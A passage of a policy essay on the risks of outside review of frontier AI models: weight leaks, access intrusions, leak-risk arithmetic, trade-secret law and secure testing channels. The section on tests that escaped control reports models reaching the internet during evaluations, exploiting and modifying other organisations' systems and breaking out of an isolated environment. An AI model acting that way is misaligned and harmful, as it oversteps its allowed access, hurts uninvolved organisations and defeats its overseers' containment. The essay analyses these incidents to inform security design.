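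None of these methods yields a complete copy of the weights. Distillation, training a second model on the outputs of the first, can come closer to theft in its effect. The second model has different weights but may reproduce much of the original's ability without its safeguards. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated querying to distil OpenAI's models.

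Distillation and thorough testing both generally take a large number of queries, so the number alone would not reveal a dishonest reviewer. But the developer knows who the reviewer is and roughly what tests to expect, which it does not know about an ordinary customer. Customers can also attempt distillation once the model is on sale, so a reviewer's queries add risk mainly before release, or when the reviewer gets something that customers do not, such as log-probabilities or a version without safeguards.

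### Leaks by outsiders who held copies

Two well-known leaks of model weights came from outsiders who had been given copies by the developer. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted the complete model, including the weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Hurel and colleagues classify the case as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors along with inadequate protections. But whoever posted the files presumably did so on purpose. Meta's mistake was to give copies to many people with little to stop them from sharing the files. It could ask websites to remove the files, but it could not delete copies people had already downloaded.

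The LLaMA leak shows that when a developer hands out copies of a model, the model's security depends on the least careful recipient. It is weaker evidence of how often vetted reviewers would leak, because Meta shared LLaMA for general research, not so that a small group could examine a model it considered too dangerous to release.

In the other leak, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed version of an old model and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy to its source, but this did not stop the employee. Mensch also said that Mistral had distributed the model fairly openly, so this case does not show how a tightly controlled review would fare either. The model's age probably limited the damage, which suggests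 that a leak of weights, though permanent, does less harm as better models become widely available.

No safety reviewer is publicly known to have leaked a frontier model's weights. That is only mildly reassuring, because reviewers have seldom had white-box access to closed models and so have had few opportunities to leak their weights.

Even a larger number of reviews without a leak would leave considerable uncertainty about the leak rate. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. If each assessment carried the same independent risk, a true leak rate of just under 10% per assessment would still produce 30 assessments without a leak about one time in twenty. Such a record would make a rate of 20% very unlikely, but it would be consistent with a rate of 2% or 3%. Some leaks may also never become known.

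### Intrusions through a vendor's access

An intruder with someone's login can do a lot of damage without copying the model. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities, and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. A small group from a private Discord channel gained access on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The group entered through a vendor's environment, apparently with help from someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models. Fortune (2026) reported that the guess drew on information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

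Anthropic said it had no evidence that the intrusion had affected its core systems. It later reported that it had revoked the access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes what may be the same episode, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises it. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They reached several models, including Mythos Preview, which ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The route stayed open for several weeks, with Mythos Preview available for about two of them, but nobody took any model weights. After an outside tip, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route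 the same day.

The intruders could use the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could end their access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. They could still keep anything the model had already written. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought distillation was by far the greatest worry about the stolen key, since it would have turned temporary use into something closer to a lasting copy.

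The people who misused this access were not reviewing the model, but a reviewer's login could be misused in the same way. A stolen reviewer login could also be more useful to a thief than a customer's, since reviewers often need versions with the safeguards off.

### Reviewers whose tests escaped control

The most relevant failures by actual reviewers happened in tests of models' hacking ability. Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for several developers, mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. According to The National CIO Review's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test*, Meta's Muse Spark model used the connection to exploit a flaw in another company's systems and modify part of them. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*.

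Irregular said the same problem caused incidents that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations, all built by the same partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months.

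A government reviewer had a similar failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

In all of these incidents, containment failed and the models acted on systems they should not have touched, but none of the accounts describes anyone obtaining weights, trade secrets or hazardous test details. The incidents still count as harm from outside review, and the organisations harmed had nothing to do with the review. But keeping reviewers out would not remove the danger, because developers' own tests can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for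 sharing AI models.

The incidents also give some reason to doubt reviewers' own security. Irregular has expertise in attacking computer systems, but it still made an error in setting up its own. A firm that leaves a test environment open to the internet could make the same mistake with a folder of test results.

### Lapses at bodies with official power

None of the outsiders in the AI cases could block a developer's product. Regulators and inspectors in other industries do have that kind of power, and some have lost or abused protected material.

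The European Medicines Agency recommends whether the EU should authorise medicines. In December 2020, while assessing the first Covid-19 vaccines, the agency announced that intruders had broken into its systems. They had accessed documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for their vaccine. Some of the stolen material appeared online in January 2021, and the agency said the perpetrators had altered some correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines.

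The attack came when the agency's decision mattered most. Binding review of AI would create similar moments before each major release. An attacker could use stolen review documents to discredit the decision as well as to copy the product. The agency was still able to do its job, and the EU authorised the vaccine less than two weeks after the breach was announced.

Ronald Harris, a programmer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board in the early 1990s, had access to the source code of gambling machines so that he could check them for cheating. He used that access to rig slot machines, and later to predict the results of keno, a lottery-like game. Harris was caught in 1995 after an accomplice tried to collect a $100,000 keno prize in Atlantic City.

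Harris profited from his understanding of the code and did not need to publish it or sell it to a competitor. A rule against removing files would not have stopped him. A person reviewing an AI model who discovers a reliable bypass has the same kind of knowledge, and could use it themselves or describe it to someone else from memory.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of US public companies, including KPMG. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former board staff leaked confidential information to KPMG about which of its audits the board planned to inspect. One had left the board to work for KPMG, and another was hoping for a job there. KPMG used the information to go back over audit files before the inspectors saw them. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams.

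In an AI review, the equivalent would be an employee of the reviewer passing unpublished test questions to a developer so that the developer could make a dangerous model look safe. The secrecy objection doesn't cover this kind of leak because it is about leaks that harm the developer. This leak would benefit the developer, so the reviewer could not count on the developer's security team to prevent it.

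These three breaches, each in a different industry, show that official status and a legal duty of confidence are not enough to keep protected material safe. They cannot be used to estimate a leak rate, because they are remembered for becoming scandals. Regulators have handled confidential material for decades, mostly without comparable publicity.

### The exposure that already exists

Reviewers would join the many people, most obviously employees, who already have some access to a developer's models or secrets. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, alleging that he took information about the hardware and software of the company's AI data centres. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

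The same article rates frontier developers' security as roughly equivalent to level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 3 should disrupt criminal gangs and insiders but not attackers with the resources of a state. If that rating is right, a capable government may already have a fair chance of stealing weights directly from a developer.

Renting computing power from a cloud company adds to a developer's exposure, because the company's staff may have physical or administrative access to the machines that run the model. Encryption and access controls can limit what those staff see, but a developer that says no outsider should be allowed near its weights would have to explain why it accepts the cloud company's staff.

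Contractors have had wide access to the models themselves. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms could use models without the company's biological weapons filters. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations, and together they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted them, often without a process that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers the filters were meant to block. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging.

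Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

Anthropic also gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, according to The Next Web. Letting a few dozen reviewers prompt an unfiltered model would therefore only slightly increase the number of people with access to one.

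The comparison does not extend to weights, because the 50,000 contractors could use the models but had no copies of them, and the same seems to be true of the partner organisations. A review scheme that gave five bodies a copy each would put weights outside the systems of developers and their cloud hosts, which developers have mostly avoided. Reviewers who read internal test reports would also see information that feedback contractors never saw, such as a list of known weaknesses in the filters.

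Existing exposure is also a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic regarded the missing filters as a failure and fixed the problem. Anthropic says it has also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. As developers tighten their security, a reviewer whose security stays the same will account for a larger share of the total risk.

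### An illustrative sum

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the added risk depends on the form of access. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of losing its weights through its own staff, suppliers and systems. Five reviewers then receive copies, and each has a 1% chance a year of leaking its copy.

The easiest way to combine these risks is to calculate the chance that nothing leaks. Over a year, the developer keeps the weights safe with probability 0.95, and each of the five reviewers does so with probability 0.99. If the risks are independent, the chance of no leak that year is 0.95 × 0.99⁵, or about 0.903, so the chance of at least one leak is about 9.7%.

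Now suppose that the reviewers hold no copies and work through one controlled channel on the developer's systems, and that this channel has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights each year. The chance of a year without a leak is 0.95 × 0.999, or about 0.949, so the yearly chance of a leak is about 5.1%.

| Invented scenario | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| No outside reviewers | 5% | 22.6% |
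| Five reviewers with copies, 1% each | 9.7% | 39.8% |
| One controlled channel, 0.1% | 5.1% | 23.0% |

If the baseline risk is *b* and each of *n* reviewers adds a risk *r*, the total is 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ, of which the reviewers add (1 − *b*) × [1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ]. With a 5% baseline and five reviewers, each holding a copy and adding a 1% risk, the increase is about 4.7 percentage points. With a 20% baseline, it is still 3.9 points. A higher baseline makes the increase smaller in proportion but only slightly reduces its absolute size, so an advocate of review cannot dismiss the added risk by pointing out that developers are already insecure.

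The assumed risk for each reviewer matters much more. If each of the five had only a 0.1% chance of leaking its copy, the total would be about 5.5%. If a badly built channel had a 2% chance of letting the weights out, the total would be 6.9%, higher than with five very careful reviewers holding copies. To justify a low estimate for "controlled access", the designer has to show what would prevent the weights from leaving.

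The same numbers give a rough estimate of how much review must reduce the risk of a wrongly approved release to justify the added risk of stolen weights. If the two events were equally harmful, the scheme with five copies would have to lower the yearly chance of such a release by at least 4.7 percentage points, and the controlled channel by only 0.1 points. In practice the harms would differ, and the harm from a theft would depend partly on whether the thief kept the weights private or published them.

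The sum covers weights only. Test reports and trade secrets need separate estimates.

### Why the risks are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that leaks in different places are independent, but the incidents of 2026 suggest they are not. One firm's misconfigured test environment affected both Anthropic and Meta, whose risks would have seemed separate. Several reviewers might likewise use the same cloud host, login software or specialist contractor, and a single flaw there could expose them all.

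Shared causes do not necessarily make a leak more likely in a given year. With the individual risks in the example unchanged, the chance of at least one leak could range from 5%, if reviewers leaked only in years when the developer did too, to 10%, if no two leaks ever fell in the same year. If leaks were independent, the chance would be 9.7%, near the top of that range. The expected number of leaks is one every ten years in each case, but shared causes make them cluster.

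One leak can also lead to another, so the estimates of the individual risks are themselves too low. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview reportedly used information stolen from Mercor to find it. A reviewer's notes might similarly help an intruder attack the developer if they described its network or named the staff who can approve access. An estimate that counted only leaks from the reviewer would miss this harm, because it would appear as a breach of the developer's own systems.

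A thief who wants a particular model will look for the least secure place that holds it. If the developer improves its defences while five reviewers keep copies on ordinary office systems, the thief has reason to target the reviewers, and their risk rises even if they change nothing. A leak rate from a time when nobody was targeting reviewers would understate that risk.

Dependence can also favour review, because a reviewer that examines a developer's security might find a weakness and get it fixed. In the example, lowering the developer's own risk from 5% to 4.9% would cancel out the risk added by the controlled channel. Offsetting the risk added by five copies would require cutting the developer's own risk almost to zero.

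A designer could replace some of the invented numbers with evidence. Hurel and colleagues recommend collecting data from real evaluations on which threats materialise and which controls work. For estimating risk, the records should include near misses and the number of reviews without incident, because a rate can't be calculated from failures alone. They should also list the hosts, tools and contractors each reviewer used, so that anyone relying on several reviewers can see whether one fault would affect them all.

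## Protecting trade secrets when review is compulsory

A leaked trade secret does most of its damage when it reaches a competitor. Governments have long required companies to disclose secrets before selling pesticides, medicines and other products. The rules developed to protect those secrets answer much of the trade-secret objection to binding review, although some are poorly suited to AI.

### What ends a trade secret

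A trade secret can keep its legal protection after an outsider sees it. US law requires the owner to make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, so a company can share it with engineers, suppliers and lawyers who have a duty to keep it confidential. The owner loses protection by publishing the information or giving it to people who have no such duty.

A developer that shows its training methods to a reviewer bound by a duty of confidence still has a trade secret. If the reviewer passes the methods on, the developer can sue the reviewer and a rival that knew or should have known where they came from. The lawsuit may come too late, though, because a court can award money but can't make widely known methods secret again.

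The duty of confidentiality can come from a contract or from the law that sets up the review. When review is compulsory, the duty must be in the law, because otherwise a developer could hold up the review by haggling over the terms of a nondisclosure agreement.

### Leaks to a rival through a shared reviewer

A trade secret's owner usually finds out if it leaks to the public, but may never find out if it leaks to a rival. Suppose an evaluator learns at one developer that an expensive stage of training turned out to be unnecessary. Months later, at a second developer, the evaluator sees engineers preparing the same stage and asks whether they need it. That question could save the second developer millions of dollars, even though the evaluator shared no documents and may not realise they revealed anything.

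Lawsuits offer little help with leaks of this kind. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of getting secrets through a former xAI engineer, but a judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to steal them (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). A developer would find it even harder to prove that a rival had benefited from a reviewer's passing remark, so preventing leaks matters more than compensating developers for them.

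One remedy is a conflict rule, which bars a reviewer from working for, or owning shares in, the companies it reviews or their rivals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models for the US government. Agreements with their sponsoring agencies restrict these centres' outside work, so the centres do not depend on developers' money. A private evaluator that could serve only one developer would carry no secrets to rivals but, unlike the centres, would rely for its income on the company whose products it might have to block.

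Staff can also take secrets with them when they change jobs. A cooling-off period makes them wait before joining a company they have reviewed or one of its competitors. It might have prevented part of the KPMG scandal, since one of the leakers had moved from the oversight board to KPMG. California, where many of the developers are based, voids most contracts that stop a worker from joining a competitor, so a cooling-off period there may need to be in the statute, not just in the evaluator's employment contracts. Its length should depend on how long the secrets stay valuable. In a field where methods quickly become outdated, a year might be enough, and a much longer ban would deter the few people qualified to do the work.

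An evaluator with several clients can also give each one a separate team with separate files, as law firms do when their clients' interests conflict. This is more reliable at keeping documents from passing between teams than at keeping staff from talking. It also loses some of the benefit of a shared reviewer, who might notice that one developer has skipped a test that every other developer runs. A small central group could still make such comparisons if the teams sent it their findings but left out the developers' training methods.

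### What the US government may demand

The main constitutional argument against compulsory disclosure in the US comes from the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984.

Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register its pesticides for sale. The law let the agency publish some of the data and use it when considering rivals' applications, which could spare the rivals the cost of repeating the studies. Monsanto argued that this amounted to taking its property. The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but held that the outcome depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. The law had changed over time, so the Court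 reached different answers for different periods:

- **Before October 1972:** the statute did not address how the agency could use or disclose the data. Monsanto had no promise to rely on, and there was no taking.
- **October 1972 to September 1978:** the statute promised confidentiality for data that the company had marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- **From October 1978:** the statute set out in advance what the agency could use and disclose. Monsanto submitted data knowing the terms, so there was no taking.

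The Court reasoned that when a company knows the conditions, and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest, submitting data in return for the benefits of registration "can hardly be called a taking". It also refused to block the scheme over data from the middle period, because Monsanto could sue for compensation instead. A law on AI review is therefore much easier to defend if it states from the start who will see a developer's secrets and what they may do with them than if it promises secrecy and later changes the terms.

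Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in part, distinguished the agency's publication of a company's data from its own use of that data to judge another company's application. The same distinction would help in AI review. A reviewer that finds a way around one model's filters and tries it on a competitor's model uses what it learned from the first developer but reveals little to the competitor. If it told the competitor to copy the first developer's filter design, it would disclose the secret. A statute could let reviewers use what they learn from one developer to test other developers' models, but forbid them to recommend the first developer's designs to its competitors.

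Developers would have grounds for trying to limit *Monsanto*. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that selling raisins was not a special government benefit comparable to a permit to sell dangerous pesticides. A developer could argue the same about releasing software. In 2002, a federal appeals court also struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit ingredient lists to the state. But Massachusetts could have published those lists, and the government in *Horne* claimed part of the growers' crop. A reviewer that keeps the information confidential leaves most of a secret's value with the developer, so a court would have much less reason to find a taking.

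### What happens to secrets in government files

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The penalties include up to a year in prison and dismissal. As the Court noted in *Monsanto*, the Act does not guarantee confidentiality, since another law may authorise the disclosure. The Act also generally does not cover private evaluators' staff. If the government hands a review to an outside firm, it needs to write equivalent penalties for that firm's staff into the law.

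Developers may also worry that anyone could request their documents from a government reviewer under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Exemption 4 of the Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use. Commercial information can now count as confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to do the same. Nobody has to show that its release would cause substantial competitive harm. Agencies normally warn a company before releasing its information, and the company can go to court to stop them.

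Existing law thus protects developers' trade secrets fairly well against public release by a federal agency, but less well when reviewers are private or when secrets leak to rivals.

### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013 has tested how courts respond when an AI developer says that disclosure would destroy its trade secrets. Since January 2026, the law has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data that covers 12 topics, including the sources and size of the datasets. It applies to models released since 2022. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak and was too vague. The next day, xAI published a summary that it said revealed no trade secrets.

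On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not explained what was distinctive about its own (PPC Land, 2026). The company did not claim that its datasets were unique, or much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. A company that sues over a trade secret in that part of the US must describe it precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

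xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, and developers still had to publish their summaries, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that the company had still not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. One of the judges asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end.

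*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the law's coverage of models released before it existed would help xAI. Unlike Monsanto after 1978, developers of those models could not have known the conditions in advance. But OpenAI and Anthropic published their own summaries without suing, which makes it harder to argue that compliance must reveal anything valuable.

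xAI came closer to winning on free speech than on trade secrets. Judge Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would prevail, though not a likelihood. A win for xAI on appeal could undermine other transparency laws, as legal experts warned in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The danger to binding review would probably be smaller. AB 2013 makes developers speak to the public, while a reviewer mainly needs them to hand over evidence in confidence. A duty to publish the results would be more exposed to the same argument.

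### How current regimes handle secrets

Regimes in Europe and the US make very different demands on developers. The table compares their position in December 2026.

| Regime | What it may demand | Protection for secrets | Power over a release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, access to the model through an interface or other technical means, source code | Requests limited to what is strictly necessary, a duty of confidence, deletion when the need ends | The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | In force, with Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models from August 2026 |
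| EU code of practice | Safety framework and model reports for the Commission's AI Office, outside evaluation in most cases | Published summaries may omit sensitive commercial information | None of its own | Voluntary, in use since 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Public safety framework and release reports, incident reports to the state | Developers may redact trade secrets but must explain the redactions | None, but fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
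| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Code, training data, weights and details of training, on request | General federal law, including the Trade Secrets Act | Ban on deployment by developers that do not take part | A bill introduced in September 2025 |
| US framework under the June 2026 order | Access for up to 30 days before release to selected partners | Terms that the government has not published | None under the order | Voluntary, completed in August 2026 |

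The EU AI Act comes closest to binding review, though the Commission does not have to approve a model before release. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Commission must give its reasons when it asks for access, and any experts it appoints must be independent of AI providers. Article 78 requires everyone involved to keep the information they obtain confidential. Developers that refuse access or ignore a required measure face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

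The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it send the AI Office fuller reports than they publish, so the regulator can see trade secrets without competitors seeing them. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

SB 53 relies more on publication and gives no outside body a right to test the model. Developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish, and the state must leave trade secrets out of its own reports. Sokhansanj calls these provisions a safety valve that may weaken transparency but reduces the risk of a successful takings claim.

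The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let the Department of Energy demand the most from developers, including their models' weights. It would ban developers from deploying a model if they don't take part in testing, but not if the model fails. Review would therefore be compulsory but carry no veto, and the department would still take custody of weights. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

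### The unpublished US framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up the US government's own arrangement for reviewing models. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release, but the final order made the review voluntary and cut it to 30 days. The order also bars interpreting its testing provisions as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

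The review covers models' hacking abilities. Under the order, officials set a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed it. Developers of those models can give the government early access. They can also work with it to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, that may use the model before general release.

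Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline. It is supposed to set out the rules on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to make the framework public.

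Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, requested the framework in August and sued for it on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's case that the executive branch is deciding which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without outside oversight. The government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. This was despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

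Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the records it withheld. One is the seven-page framework itself. Another is a seven-page draft executive order from May, the only record the government identified as covering the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. The government withheld the framework and the messages on national security grounds. It also claimed that the messages contained confidential commercial information, because the partners' names came from customer lists that companies had submitted. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

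### When the rules are secret too

A review can be fair while keeping a developer's evidence confidential if outsiders can see the rules and judge whether they are sensible. If the rules are also secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewer followed them or treated developers alike. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the National Security Agency's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. The government has also published no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company it rejects cannot tell what to change.

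Secret rules also favour the developers that have seen them. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. The framework at first exempted US models with openly available weights, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). But the administration was soon considering extending it to them, so their developers could become subject to rules they had no chance to read.

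Secrecy about the rules can weaken the protection of trade secrets. A developer deciding whether to take part needs to know who will see its material and what happens if someone leaks it, and the framework is supposed to specify both. Unpublished terms would also cause legal trouble if review became compulsory, because the government's best defence under *Monsanto* is that the company knew the conditions when it submitted its data.

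Officials have defended the secrecy on grounds of national security and because the document is still evolving. National security is a convincing reason to keep the benchmark secret. If the test questions were public, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities the government was looking for. National security is a much less convincing reason to hide deadlines, conflict-of-interest rules, rights of appeal and the duties of officials who handle secrets. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a US think tank, made this distinction in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). He accepted that the benchmark might need to be classified, but said, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works."

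### Overbroad claims and real secrets

Governments and developers both have reason to claim too much secrecy. They face little penalty for a false claim, while releasing a document that turns out to matter can be embarrassing or expensive. xAI's difficulty in naming a specific secret suggests that some claims rest on a general dislike of disclosure. This evidence is limited, though, because xAI may have been vague to avoid giving away part of a secret in a public lawsuit.

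Developers have a competitive interest in keeping their methods secret. Lawyers say in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* that companies are turning to trade-secret lawsuits because other intellectual property law gives AI technology relatively little protection and competition for engineers is fierce. Patents would not solve the problem, because an inventor has to publish the method to get one. A cheaper way to train a model may be worth a great deal, but only until competitors work it out.

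The interest in trade secrecy is strongest for unpublished training methods and weakest for records of failures. A company may badly want to hide a failed safeguard test, but mostly because of how customers and regulators would react, rather than because the result would help a competitor build a better model. The details of the failure may still be hazardous, which is a separate reason to withhold them and calls for different precautions.

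Many trade secret claims also justify withholding information from the public but not from a reviewer. xAI's fear that rivals would copy its choice of data is a reason not to publish that choice, but it doesn't justify withholding it from someone who has a duty of confidence and works for no competitor. If a reviewer lacks either safeguard, the developer has a much better case for refusing. Conflict-of-interest rules therefore help the reviewer as well as the developer, because they remove a legitimate reason to withhold evidence.

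### Settling disputes over secrecy

A binding scheme needs a way to test individual confidentiality claims without revealing the information they protect. US courts have had such a method for public records since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), which requires the agency to list what it is withholding and give a reason for each item. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked for such an index, and for an estimate of how much of each partly secret document the government could not release. The index the group eventually received disclosed none of the documents' text, but it gave the group and the court specific claims to examine. One can argue, for example, that the names of trusted partners should stay secret but the rules for choosing them should not.

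A developer under review could prepare a similar list. For each item, it would describe the material in general terms, give the reason for secrecy, and say whether it wanted to withhold the item from the public, particular reviewers or the whole reviewing body. The reviewer would already have stated the question behind its request, and could then narrow the request or contest the claim. The table shows how some claims might turn out in the review of a model that could help with biological weapons.

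| Item | Claim against publication | Claim against the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe for the training data | Strong, because rivals could copy it | Fairly strong if a list of excluded topics would answer the question |
| Report of a failed safeguard test | Strong for the method used, weak for the fact of failure | Weak, because the decision depends on it |
| Names of customers with early access | Plausible, because rivals could approach them | Weak if the review covers who gets access |
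| Emails complaining that testing was rushed | Weak as a trade secret | Weak, because they bear on whether the tests were adequate |

When the two sides disagree, a neutral person should decide. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for fair arbitration would suit these disputes, as would the US court practice of appointing a special master, a neutral expert who can read disputed documents privately and rule on them. The neutral person should be able to order compromises, such as letting one named reviewer read a document on the developer's premises. Rulings need to come within days. Until there is a ruling, the developer should keep the document and the review deadline should be paused.

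The scheme also needs to discourage false claims. A developer whose claims mostly fail could have to pay for the proceedings, and a reviewer that keeps asking for irrelevant material could have to get permission for further requests. Using a neutral person means one more person would see the secrets, but that person would see only the disputed items and could read them on the developer's systems without taking a copy.

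## Letting reviewers test a model without holding it

Duties of confidence and conflict-of-interest rules discourage reviewers from leaking secrets, but they give no protection once an intruder has broken into a reviewer's computers. An intruder can't steal the weights from a reviewer who never holds a copy, so the designer of a review can avoid much of the risk of weight theft by choosing where the tests run.

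The reviewer can test the model through a special interface on the developer's systems, in a supervised room on the developer's premises, or inside a secure enclave.

### Three channels for testing

With an interface, the reviewer sends requests over the internet to the developer's servers, which carry them out. The developer decides which operations to permit and can log every request. An interface can let reviewers fine-tune the model and test versions of it without safeguards, the two kinds of deeper access best supported by evidence.

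The reviewer has to trust the developer to run the right model and return its real answers. The developer also receives every test question, and even an honest developer might accidentally include stored questions in the training data for its next model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 models.

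In a supervised room, the reviewer uses a computer that the developer provides, normally with no internet connection, and staff check whatever the reviewer takes out. The federal court for Northern California already has a model order for patent cases under which the opposing side's experts read source code on such a computer. This arrangement suits reviews of internal test reports, filter settings and code, and the reviewer can question the staff who wrote them. GovAI notes that onsite evaluations are common in fields such as nuclear power, while most outside evaluations of frontier AI have given no access to developers' live internal systems. Reviewers can still remember what they read, and supervisors can watch how they work.

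The developer loads the model and the reviewer loads the tests into an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the hardware keeps both encrypted in memory while they run. This keeps each side's secrets from the other, but it requires both to trust the company that made the chip.

| Channel | What it allows | What the developer must trust | What the reviewer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
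| Interface | Prompts, unprotected versions, fine-tuning, selected internals | Its own access controls and the reviewer's care with logins and results | The developer's word about which model ran and what happens to the questions |
| Supervised room | Documents, code, interviews and, in principle, any test of the model | Its supervisors and the reviewer's discretion | The developer's computer, and supervisors who can see the reviewer's methods |
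| Enclave | Programs that both sides have approved | The chip maker, the software in the enclave and the limits on what leaves | The chip maker, the software and whoever has physical control of the machine |

### How a test in an enclave works

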